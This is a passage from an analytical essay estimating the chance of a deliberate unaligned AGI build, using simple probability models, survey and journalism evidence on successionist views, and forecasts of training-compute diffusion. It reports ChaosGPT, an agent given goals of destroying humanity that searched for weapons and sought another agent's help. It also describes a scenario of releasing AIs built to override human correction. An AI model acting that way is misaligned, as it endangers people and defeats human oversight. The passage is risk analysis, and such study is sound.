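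Writers on other catastrophes have used the same arithmetic. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) describes a world of 10 billion people in which 500 have a "doomsday button". Each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pushing it by accident, which gives a 99 per cent chance that civilisation collapses within a decade. The example concerns accidents, but the formula also applies to deliberate builders because it does not depend on motive. The example treats every push as fatal, so the 1 per cent already includes the chance of success.

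### The expected number of successes

The answer depends almost entirely on the product Nms, the expected number of deliberate unaligned builds in the period if nothing changed after the first. If 10,000 people could build AGI, 1 in 1,000 of them would try, and 1 in 10 attempts would succeed, the expected number is 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1.

When each actor's chance is small, the probability that nobody succeeds is very close to e^(−Nms), where e is about 2.718. The expected number of successes, Nms, therefore determines the approximate probability of at least one build.

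| Expected successes (Nms) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 per cent |
| 0.1 | 10 per cent |
| 0.5 | 39 per cent |
| 0.7 | 50 per cent |
| 1 | 63 per cent |
| 2 | 86 per cent |
| 3 | 95 per cent |
| 4.6 | 99 per cent |

When the expected number of successful builders is one, there is still more than a one-in-three chance that nobody succeeds. Near-certainty requires an expected number of three, which is where the 3 in the shortcut comes from.

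The result depends on the product of the three inputs, so a tenfold rise in the number of capable actors has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the share who would try or in the success rate. Two people will get the same answer if one thinks successionist builders are ten times rarer than the other does, but also thinks ten times as many actors will be able to build AGI.

The expected number of successes also shows how much a given change would reduce the risk. Suppose better policing makes attempts ten times less likely to succeed. If the expected number was 3, it falls to 0.3, and the probability of a build drops from 95 per cent to 26 per cent. If it was 30, it falls to 3, and a build is still 95 per cent likely. This difference is hard to see from the initial probability alone, which is already close to 100 per cent at 5 expected successes and can hardly rise further at 30.

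The expected number rises about sixtyfold as the chance of at least one build goes from 5 per cent to 95 per cent. People can easily disagree by more than that about how likely a rare event is. Klotz (2015, *mBio*) calculated the chance that a dangerous pathogen escapes into the community through an infected worker from at least one of 30 laboratories. With an annual chance of 2 in 1,000 per laboratory, based on data from the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the chance over ten years was 45 per cent. With an annual chance of one in a million, from an analysis by the virologist Ron Fouchier, it was 0.03 per cent. The formula and the number of laboratories were the same, so the whole difference came from the annual chance per laboratory, which in this case people could at least compare with records of past accidents.

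### How long it would take

The calculation so far covers a fixed period. One can also fix the number of actors and calculate how long it would take for one of them to succeed. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) provides a model for this. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, was mainly worried about engineered plagues, but the model isn't specific to any technology.

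He supposes that N independent actors are each able to end civilisation, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any given year. P is the annual chance for a single actor. It already combines trying with succeeding, so it corresponds to ms with a period of one year. Civilisation survives one year if all N actors fail to end it, and it survives y years if that happens y times in a row. The chance of this is

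(1 − P)^(Ny).

The median survival time is the number of years after which the chance of survival has fallen to one half. For small P it is about 0.7/(NP) years.

In his example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to bring about the collapse of civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. Multiplying the two gives 0.003 expected collapses a year. Dividing 0.693 (which rounds to 0.7) by 0.003 gives a median survival time of 231 years. With ten times as many biologists, the median falls to 23 years. The chance of collapse would reach 95 per cent, or near-certainty, after a little over four times the median, which is about 1,000 years in the first case and 100 years in the second.

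A deliberate unaligned build counts as having happened once the AGI is completed, whether or not civilisation then ends. If 10,000 capable actors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of completing an unaligned AGI, the median wait for the first would be about 7 years, and a build would be near-certain within 30.

The model holds N constant, although the number of capable actors would probably grow as AGI became cheaper to build. It also treats each actor's decision as independent from year to year. Someone who has firmly decided against building an unaligned AGI this year will probably decide the same next year, so each additional year with the same actors adds less risk than the formula implies.

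To estimate how many people could make a civilisation-ending plague, Sotos used authorship of scientific articles as a proxy. About 180,000 people had written five or more articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing such a plague, civilisation's median survival time would be 3.8 years.

He also considered the case in which making a plague takes a great deal of money as well as knowledge. At a cost of $50 billion, only two dozen people and families in the world could afford it. At $10 billion there would be 228, and at $1 billion there would be 2,755. If each again has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a collapse, the median survival time is 251 years with 2,755 of them, about 3,000 years with 228, and about 29,000 years with two dozen. A fiftyfold fall in cost therefore increases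 the yearly risk more than a hundredfold, assuming that the less wealthy are just as likely to cause a collapse.

Neither proxy shows that anybody can make such a plague. Publishing five papers on genetic techniques is evidence of skill, but it does not show that the author could design, produce and spread a microbe that ends civilisation. The one-in-a-million chance is also an assumption, which Sotos thinks is probably too low but does not derive from any record of people who tried. The median time to collapse of 3.8 years, published in 2021, implies that civilisation would more likely than not have collapsed by now. It has not, which is weak evidence that at least one of his two figures was too high.

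In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), the mathematician Cooper made a related argument about alien civilisations. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why there is so little sign of them if the Earth is nothing special. Cooper proposed that any species able to travel in space will almost immediately use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

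How long such a species lasts depends on whether each individual's probability covers only attempting to end it or also succeeding. In a hypothetical civilisation of 10 billion people, each with a 1 in 10 million chance per year of ending it, there would be 1,000 expected successes a year, and the median survival time would be about six hours. If the 1 in 10 million were instead the chance that a person makes an attempt, and only one attempt in ten million succeeded, the median would be about 7,000 years. In the terms used for AGI, the 1 in 10 million would then be m, and s would be tiny.

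Sotos and Cooper's model provides a method and shows roughly how strongly the result depends on its inputs. They measured nothing about AI, so the model doesn't estimate how many people would build an unaligned AGI on purpose.

### Actors with different chances

A single m and a single s treat all capable actors as interchangeable, which they would not be. A wealthy successionist with his own data centre is far more likely to produce an unaligned AGI than an engineer who has never given the idea a thought. If actor i has his own probability pᵢ of trying and succeeding, the probability of at least one build is

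1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N).

In an appendix, Sotos gives a way to do this in one's head. It takes one probability as the baseline, and someone whose chance is k times the baseline counts as k people. Three people with six times the baseline chance therefore count as 18 instead of 3, which adds 15 to the total. The method works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so the probabilities can be added. He recommends it only if nobody's chance is above about 0.1, where the approximation is off by about 5 per cent.

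Consider an invented population of 10,105 capable actors, with probabilities for a ten-year period.

| Group | Number | Chance that each produces a build | Expected builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interest in succession | 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| Sympathetic to it | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Committed and well equipped | 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.5 |

The total is 0.61 expected builds, the same as for 610,000 people at the baseline of one in a million. The chance of at least one build is about 47 per cent. The five people in the last row contribute more than four-fifths of that total, though they are only about 1 in 2,000 of the population. Doubling the first group would raise the chance by only about half a percentage point, while adding five more people to the last group would raise it to about 69 per cent.

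When actors have different chances of success, using the average for everyone understates the chance of at least one build, though often by very little. If 100 actors each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one build is 63 per cent. If two of them have a 50 per cent chance each and the other 98 have no chance, the average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one build is 75 per cent. If one is certain to succeed and the other 99 have no chance, the average is the same, but the chance of at least one build is 100 per cent.

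The same effect appears in the survival times for Sotos's group of 2,755 wealthy people and families. If each has a one-in-a-million annual chance, the median survival time is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15 per cent annual chance, the median falls to 4.2 years, and the other 2,754 hardly affect it.

The point also weakens Sotos's main argument, that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the human in nearly every field, would add little to the danger. If such a machine were one more actor able to end civilisation, and no more murderous than each of the 3,000 biologists, it would shorten the median survival time by only 28 days. He then considers a machine with a 5 per cent annual chance of ending civilisation, equivalent to 50,000 biologists. By his formula, adding that machine to the 3,000 biologists would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He replies that a world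 with 50,000 such people is both nearer and more probable than a machine that wants to kill everyone. That may be so, but it is a claim about biology and people that the formula does not support. The formula supports the weaker claim that one more actor can add very little if others have already made a catastrophe almost certain.

In the limiting case, one actor is certain to try and certain to succeed. One factor in the product is then zero, so the product is zero and the chance of at least one build is 100 per cent, whatever everyone else does. Sotos similarly says of plagues that it could take "only one capable, zealous human, acting alone". If a builder is certain to try but has only an even chance of success, the probability is one half if no one else tries. But if AGI became so cheap and reliable that any serious attempt would work, one capable person determined to build an unaligned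 one would be enough to make a build certain.

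## Estimating how many capable people would try

Nobody has measured m, the share of capable actors who would attempt a deliberate unaligned build within a stated period. Most of the evidence is about opinions, and few people with an opinion ever act on it. One way to bridge the gap is to treat m as the product of three shares:

m = (share who accept humanity's replacement by AI) × (share of those who want an unaligned AGI built now) × (share of those who would attempt it).

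Suppose that 1 in 20 capable people accept replacement, that 1 in 10 of those want an unaligned AGI as soon as anyone can make one, and that 1 in 100 of those would, within ten years, risk prison and their savings trying to build one. Then m is 1 in 20,000. These figures are invented, but if they were right, someone who heard that 5 per cent of AI researchers accept human extinction and used that figure for m would overestimate it a thousandfold.

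### Capable people and the public

The relevant population is people able to build AGI, who may differ a great deal from the public. The two are related as follows:

m = (share of the public who would try) × (how many times likelier than average such people are to be capable).

If 1 in 100,000 adults would try, and those people are 20 times more likely than average to be able to build AGI, then m, the share of capable people who would try, is 1 in 5,000. If they are only a tenth as likely as average, m is 1 in a million. Even if everyone answered a public survey honestly, this 200-fold uncertainty would remain until someone found out how willingness to try correlates with ability.

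The ability to build AGI and the willingness to build an unaligned one may be correlated. People who dislike the idea of AGI tend not to learn how to build it, and working on it may change people's minds. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that the psychological pressure to adopt successionist views grows as AGI gets nearer and as a person's social circle gets closer to the people developing it. But the essay doesn't estimate how many people hold these views. A commenter objects that much the same essay could be written about belief in AI safety, and we can't use an explanation that fits both beliefs to estimate how common either is.

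Other pressures make it less likely that the same person will have both the motive and the skill. The AI companies control most of the computing power, and they have reason to avoid employees who want humanity gone. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary, recounts the case of Michael Druggan, who posted accelerationist opinions on X while he worked at xAI. Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible, and some of them welcome a machine successor. Druggan soon announced that he no longer worked there because of his posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". Someone who loses such a job loses access to a large laboratory but keeps what he learned there. Skilled engineers also have well-paid careers to lose, and people motivated by rage or despair may not get through the years of study required.

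The first of these pressures would weaken if AGI became cheap to build, because an employer's disapproval matters much less to someone who can do the work at home.

The estimate also depends on whether the capable actors are people or organisations. If 5 per cent of a laboratory's staff accept human extinction, the laboratory does not necessarily have a 5 per cent chance of deliberately building an unaligned AGI, because its leaders would have to choose to do so or an employee would have to do it without their knowledge. An employee who could copy the laboratory's model and run it elsewhere would count as a separate capable actor.

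### How many AI developers accept replacement

No survey of a representative sample of AI researchers appears to have measured how many would accept humanity's replacement by AI, let alone how many would help bring it about. Surveys do collect researchers' estimates of the probability of human extinction, but these don't measure willingness to cause it, since a researcher who answers "10 per cent" may be spending their career trying to reduce the risk.

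The figures people quote come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he wrote that more than 1 per cent of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10 per cent, seem to "feel okay with causing human extinction in the service of other goals". He based this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues.

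If "hundreds" means 300, 1 per cent is three people and 10 per cent is thirty. Three people in a random sample of 300 would be compatible with a true share of about 0.2 to 3 per cent. But Critch was describing colleagues who knew him and were willing to discuss the end of humanity with someone who worries about it, so they were not a random sample. He was also recalling what they said rather than recording answers to a fixed question. He also writes that "many" of them told him humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive, which is hard to reconcile with a figure near 1 per cent.

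On the other hand, people may be more candid with a colleague than on a survey form. The view is unpopular, and Druggan's departure from xAI gives staff a reason to keep it to themselves, so a formal survey might undercount the people who hold it.

AI Frontiers reports a different pair of estimates from Critch. He thinks about 5 per cent of AI professionals believe that AI will be fitter for survival and that humans should go extinct, as most species do, and about 10 per cent are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. If nobody belongs to both groups, the total is 15 per cent, above the top of his 2024 range. The commentary does not date the estimates or explain how he arrived at them, so they may cover a different set of people. All of these numbers are Critch's own impressions, so the new pair does not independently confirm the 2024 range.

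Critch was also considering a different danger, since he expects extinction to come mainly through the economy, as industries that serve machines displace farming, health care and others that serve people, while between 1 and 10 per cent of humans willingly tolerate it. Estimating how many people are "okay with" that outcome suits his purpose, because a gradual process needs only people who will go along with it, whereas a deliberate unaligned build needs someone to set out to do it.

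### What the journalism establishes

Reporters have shown that some influential people hold the view and that some of them will defend it in public. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes Sutton as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". It also reports that Page has dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense", though that account is second-hand. David Price, who wrote the *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", had usually divided AI leaders into optimists about alignment and people who feared extinction. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes his surprise at meeting a "third type of person, asking, what's the big deal, anyway?"

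Journalists disagree with some of the people they quote about how common the view is. Samuel, describing Faggella's September 2025 symposium, writes that successionism "is not a fringe view". In Price's essay, excerpted by Slashdot, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier says that "the number of people who hold that belief is small", though they occupy "stations of great influence". Both could be right, because if 3 per cent of a leading laboratory's staff held the view, they would be a small minority but too many to call a fringe.

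The symposium was by invitation only, and Faggella was looking for people interested in a worthy successor, so the proportion of successionists in the room would be a poor guide to the proportion at the companies they came from. Attendance did not imply agreement either, since one keynote speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, argued for keeping AI as a tool. Another guest was a biologist who wanted to merge people with AI. To attend, Samuel had to agree to quote only the keynote speakers by name. Her report shows that at least one researcher at a major AI company was content for humans not to survive. Estimating how common his view is would require knowing how many of his colleagues did not attend and what they thought.

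Samuel also lists prominent investors and executives who have praised effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that intelligence need not stay in living bodies. But someone who puts "e/acc" in a social media profile may just want faster technology and less regulation, so counting every such person as a successionist would greatly inflate the estimate.

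### Definitions that move the count

Torres objects that the word "successionism" makes the group look too small because it leaves out a larger group of people who want to become posthuman themselves. Many of them strongly oppose AI successors, which in Torres's words would displace humanity "like an invasive species let loose on an island".

Some of that larger group say ordinary humans could live alongside the posthumans. Torres calls this the coexistence view and finds it implausible, because people would be useless to their successors and would use up resources the successors wanted. If Torres is right, then whatever advocates of a posthuman takeover say, wanting one amounts in practice to wanting humanity gone.

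The objection is serious for an estimate of how many people hold dangerous ambitions, but it affects m less, because people who hope to be uploaded need an aligned AGI. Torres also describes their plan as building an aligned superintelligence that makes the transformation possible. Counting everyone whose project might end the species could multiply the total many times over while adding very few people who would deliberately build an unaligned AGI.

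Critch's definition is also broad, since it includes anyone who foresees AI causing human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it. He lists six attitudes that can lead to that acceptance. He doesn't say which of them would make a person want an unaligned AGI, so the last column gives the answers his descriptions suggest.

| Attitude in Critch's list | What the person cares about | Would he want an unaligned AGI? |
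|---|---|---|
| Egoism or tribalism | His own goals or his group's | No, he wants one that obeys him |
| Shortsightedness | A goal in the near future | No, though he may be careless |
| Misanthropy | Punishing or removing humanity | Perhaps, but an obedient weapon would also do |
| Sacrificial transhumanism | A transhuman future, even at humanity's expense | Rarely, since he needs the machine's help |
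| Romance with AI | An artificial loved one | Perhaps, if he wants to set it free |
| "AI parentism" | AI as humanity's children | More likely than the others |

The first two attitudes are probably the most common, since most people have goals of their own and many think mainly about the near future. As Critch points out, a successionist's AI might be perfectly aligned in the sense of obeying the successionist. Such an AI could be extremely dangerous, but building it would not count as deliberately creating unaligned AGI, because it accepts correction from a human.

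*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes how a small group might attempt omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. In the scenario, cheap simulated worlds let people commit atrocities for entertainment, talk of destroying humanity becomes normal, and several groups rehearse an attack in simulation before carrying it out. Some of the attackers want justice for past genocides or environmental harm, some want AI to make a "fresh start" without humanity's flaws, some want to end human suffering, and some want the ultimate feeling of power.

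Among people who want everyone dead, only those who want a fresh start need a machine that outlives us. The others could use a plague instead, and would presumably choose whatever was cheapest and most reliable. The attackers in the story also use AI systems as trained accomplices, and nothing suggests they have lost control of them. So a survey that counted the people who want everyone dead would not give us m. Critch and Tsimerman do not offer such a count.

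### Wanting an unaligned AGI now

Most of the people who argue for succession in public attach conditions to it. AI Frontiers quotes Sutton as saying "I think it would be OK" for AI to cause human extinction in the hypothetical case that humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. He has also called succession inevitable, and someone who believes that has little reason to risk prison to bring it about. When he says "we should not resist", he is asking people only to stay out of the way.

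Advocates of a worthy successor have a reason to wait. A machine hastily assembled from an open-weight model with its restraints removed might have no consciousness and no interest in anything Faggella values. If it then destroyed humanity, what he wants a successor to carry on would be lost. By his own standard, this would be worse than leaving humanity in charge for another century while people worked out what they were building.

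The condition is even more explicit in arguments for handing decisions to AI. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes giving AI systems most high-stakes decisions, but only "once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested". Its author also wants the systems' values to change as they reflect on moral questions. A builder working in secret would find it hard to test a system well, and a successionist builder would have rejected the requirement that it be aligned.

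Utilitarians, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, are a less clear case. A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that they are more dangerous than accelerationists, because they are more common in the leadership of AI companies and their concern for others makes their view easier to defend. If AIs could feel far more pleasure than people for the same resources, a strict utilitarian would want AIs to have nearly all the resources. The commentary describes a compromise proposed by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom in which such beings get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans keep 0.01 per cent. Building machines that respect the human share is still an alignment problem. A utilitarian also needs the machines to be conscious and happy, because replacing eight billion people with an AGI that felt nothing would reduce total wellbeing, and replacing them with one that suffered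 would be worse.

AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the developers it names would endorse human extinction, but warns that they might accept a risk of it. In its hypothetical example, the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who thought this was a terrible loss for future minds might be tempted to release AIs with utilitarian values that could take over. If those AIs were built to override human correction, releasing them would count as deliberately creating unaligned AI, or come very close to it.

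This scenario suggests that the share of people who want an unaligned AGI could change with events. While the big companies are racing, a successionist can speed up AI legally by working for one of them or starting a business. Verdon himself runs a company that aims to build the world's most efficient computers. If alignment succeeded and governments kept AI firmly under human control, speeding up AI this way would no longer lead to succession. Deliberate builders matter most in such a world, and people who are content today to let succession happen might decide that someone had to bring it about.

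Nobody knows how many capable people would deliberately try to create unaligned AGI. The conditions successionists set are real obstacles, but a determined person can persuade himself that his machine is worthy enough, particularly if he has spent years building it.

### From wishes to attempts

Survey answers are a very poor guide to destructive behaviour. In a study released in 2018, the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux asked Americans how much they agreed with statements about tearing down the social order. About 24 per cent agreed that society should be burned to the ground. That share of American adults would be around 60 million people, hardly any of whom have committed arson. People may agree with such a statement out of anger, boredom or dislike of politicians. The question was also about society, not the human species or AI, so the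 result can't be used to estimate how many people would accept AI replacing humanity either.

Even people who sincerely want humanity to end may reject violence. Critch and Tsimerman mention the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement as a group that openly calls for extinction, but the movement wants people to bring this about by choosing not to have children. Its members would count as supporters of human extinction in a survey but would add nothing to m.

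The explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* also gives a reason to expect few attempts. If people adopt successionism because it relieves their discomfort about working on AI, they don't need to act on it to feel better. They can keep their salaries and think of themselves as heroes without resigning, raising money in secret or breaking the law. An engineer who came to the belief this way might defend it well in conversation and never do anything about it.

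Clearer evidence has to come from people's actions. In the spring of 2023, a programmer released Auto-GPT, a free program that lets a language model break a goal into tasks and carry them out with little supervision. Within days, an anonymous user had set up a version called ChaosGPT and given it goals that included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance and attaining immortality. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found information about the Soviet Union's largest hydrogen bomb and posted about it on Twitter. It also tried to enlist another AI agent, which declined to help. Twitter suspended its account, and nothing else came of it.

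ChaosGPT shows that when giving a machine such a goal costs almost nothing and carries no risk, somebody will do it almost at once. Tens of thousands of people took an interest in Auto-GPT that month, and it took only one of them to create ChaosGPT. But that user posted videos of the results for an audience and may have meant it as a joke. He also knew, or could easily have guessed, that the program was too weak to hurt anyone. An attempt to build a working unaligned AGI would take money, months of work and a belief that it might succeed, so m can't be estimated by dividing one by the number of Auto-GPT users.

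The episode matters more if building AGI eventually becomes as easy as running Auto-GPT was. Some people would then type in a murderous goal as a joke or to see what happens, and they need not be successionists. With them added to the committed builders, m would be far higher than any estimate that assumes building AGI takes serious effort.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, made serious attempts to kill large numbers of people. By the mid-1990s it had about 10,000 members in Japan, including university graduates in chemistry, physics and biology, and assets probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Asahara taught that an apocalyptic war was coming. His followers tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax and released both in the Tokyo area. Neither caused any known deaths, and the anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain. They then made the nerve gas sarin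 and released it on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands.

Aum shows that an organisation can combine motive and skill even if few people have both. Its scientists had joined a religion, and their leader later put them to work on weapons. A rich or charismatic successionist could likewise recruit engineers who had never thought about replacing humanity, or who believed they were working on something else. So estimating m takes more than looking for brilliant engineers who want humanity replaced.

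Aum also offers a rare, rough figure for how many believers act on their beliefs. Japanese prosecutors charged about 190 members, or around 1 in 50 of the membership in Japan, with crimes of every kind. This figure might be too low as a guide, because the leaders kept the weapons secret from most members and never found out how many would have helped. It might also be too high, because the people who did help were following the orders of a man they revered, and most successionists have no such leader. Aum's goal was also not human extinction, since Asahara expected his faithful followers to survive the war. The case doesn't show how often such groups arise.

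### One person in a million

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper on inventions that might let small groups devastate civilisation, Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He guesses that more than one person in a million would be impossible to deter, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

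The guess is hard to use without knowing who belongs to the group. A man who would set off a nuclear bomb in revenge may have no interest in spending years on an AGI. A blackmailer might threaten to destroy a city and hope he never has to. Someone in a psychotic crisis might be impossible to deter for a week and harmless afterward, and a week is too short to train a model. All three could belong to the residual for an instant weapon, but none would be likely to deliberately build an unaligned AGI.

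The definition may also miss successionists. Many of them would say they want civilisation to continue in better hands, so asking about "destroying civilisation" would not identify them. Some could be deterred by a long prison sentence but would go ahead if they thought nobody would catch them. Bostrom's figure leaves out this last group, but they belong in m wherever enforcement is weak.

One in a million therefore cannot serve as a strict lower limit on m, though even a share that small can matter when the population is large. The figure also covers the general population, while m is the share among people able to build AGI, who may be more or less inclined to try than other people.

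### A range for m

The evidence supports an estimate that about 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 of the individuals and small groups who could build AGI with a serious effort would try to create an unaligned one over ten years. The table shows one way to reach this range.

| Share | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept humanity's replacement | 1 in 100 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 |
| Of those, want an unaligned AGI now | 1 in 20 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 |
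| Of those, would attempt it within ten years | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| **m** | **1 in a million** | **1 in 30,000** | **1 in 1,000** |

Only the first row is based on numerical evidence about AI developers, Critch's range of 1 to 10 per cent. Using the 15 per cent from his other estimates would raise the high figure by half, a small change compared with the whole range, which spans a factor of a thousand. The second row is a judgement based on the conditions that successionists set and on how few of Critch's six attitudes call for an unaligned machine. The third row has the weakest support and so the widest range. That range includes Aum's 1 in 50, but the middle value is lower than Aum's because most successionists would have to act without a leader's orders or a movement's money.

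The wide range, which comes from combining all three low values and all three high ones, is safer because the errors in the three rows are probably related. For example, if people who talk about extinction mostly don't mean it, all three shares are lower than they appear. If the errors were independent, an overestimate in one row would often offset an underestimate in another. The range would then narrow to between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 4,000, assuming each row's range is symmetric around its middle on a logarithmic scale.

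Some situations fall outside even that range. If AGI became so cheap that most software engineers could build it, their opinions would be closer to the public's than to those of Critch's colleagues. Perhaps only 1 in 1,000 would accept replacement, and with low values in the other rows, m would be 1 in 10 million. If building it took no more effort than setting up ChaosGPT, m could be well above 1 in 1,000, because idle curiosity would be enough reason to try. For a large laboratory acting as an organisation, m is probably near the bottom of the range or below it, since many people would have to agree or fail to notice.

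A careful survey could narrow the estimate in the first row within a year. It would need to reach people with the relevant skills, protect their anonymity, and ask separately whether they expect replacement, whether they would accept it, and whether they would want it before anyone had shown that the successor was worth having. The third row would still be a guess, because few people who intended to build such a machine would admit it, and some who said they would build one might never start.

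## Estimating how many could build it, and how soon

The number of capable actors, N, depends on whether AGI becomes cheap to train from scratch, to modify after someone else has published it, or to rent.

Training an AGI from scratch probably takes thousands of specialised chips for months, an enormous amount of data, and engineers who can keep such a project running. N is then the number of organisations that can afford this, and it grows as the cost falls.

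If a developer publishes the parameters of an AGI, others can skip most of the work and expense of building one. N would jump to include everyone with the hardware to run the model and the skill to train it further. Further training usually takes a small fraction of the computing power used to train the model originally.

Millions of people could rent an AGI by sending requests to a system on a company's computers, but they would be using the company's AGI without building their own. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that the company controls this access and can add safeguards against misuse, although some companies let customers partly retrain a model. Renting therefore adds few people to N directly. It matters more because a rented AGI could give skilled help to someone building their own by another route.

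### Developers able to train the largest models

Nobody knows how much computing power an AGI needs, so researchers use the size of past training runs as a rough guide to how many people could build one. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP may pose a "systemic risk".

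Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists 33 models above that level published by mid-2025. They came from 12 developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Zhipu, Huawei and Aramco. Only xAI and Anthropic had a model that Epoch put above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it calls the Anthropic figure speculative. Many developers do not disclose how much computing they use, so Epoch inferred some of the figures from test scores. When it tried this method on models of known size, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

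Twelve is probably an undercount of those who could train such a model. The list omits secret models and firms that had the money but spent it on something else. Aramco, the Saudi oil company, is on the list, so a rich firm from another industry can evidently train one.

Forecasters expect the numbers to rise quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected that the total computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 30 to 40 per cent of it to train models for release, and divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

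| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives similar numbers, with about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in its pessimistic scenario for the industry and 528 in its optimistic one. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch database, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they used separate data.

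Both also count models, and one developer can release many. The 12 developers on Epoch's list had produced an average of almost three models each. If that ratio held, the 165 models forecast for the end of 2028 would come from about 60 developers, or fewer if the same companies kept releasing new models.

The count stays small and nearly flat if the threshold rises with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028 to come within a factor of ten of the largest run at the time. But the growing count of models above a fixed threshold is a better guide to N, because AGI is defined by comparison with skilled people, not with the best AI of the day. Even that count may understate how fast N grows, because the computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability keeps falling.

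### Wider access without equality

Pilz and colleagues describe what happens as training gets cheaper. In their model, a developer invests i dollars, and the price of hardware determines how many operations this buys, f_h(i). The quality of the algorithms then determines how well the resulting AI performs:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

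An improvement of this kind has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which benefits everyone, including those with the biggest budgets. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual who all want the same new capability. The large investor gets it first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual has it, the large investor has something much better.

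If AGI follows this pattern, a few very rich developers will build it first, and small groups will be able to build it only later, when the leaders have stronger systems. Whether or not that head start protects anyone, it doesn't reduce N, because a successionist builder needs only a working AGI, not the best one.

The leaders might lose their advantage if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra spending after that barely improved them. The same could happen with AGI if there were little useful ability to gain beyond the human level, though nobody has shown that such a limit exists.

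The simplest version of the model assumes that everyone benefits from each improvement. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer true. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. Small builders may have to wait for leaks, for employees to change jobs, or for someone else to make the same discovery.

### How fast the cost is falling

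Training a model of the same ability takes less computing each year. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3 times to 60 times. The low figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI got about 6 times from a statistical analysis of newer frontier models. In an Epoch AI newsletter, the author gives his best guess as 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

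The highest estimates come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the computing needed to reach each of several levels of ability fell between 2023 and 2025, using only models that reached a level with less computing than any earlier model. The median across the levels is a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using weights the author chose by judgement is about 60-fold. The author expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

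The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI included the later stages, where developers have recently made large gains by training models to reason. MIRI also measured how quickly others catch up with a level that somebody has already reached. A follower can catch up by training a model on a stronger model's output, a method called distillation. The Epoch newsletter describes an early example in which a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's abilities using 3 per cent of the computing.

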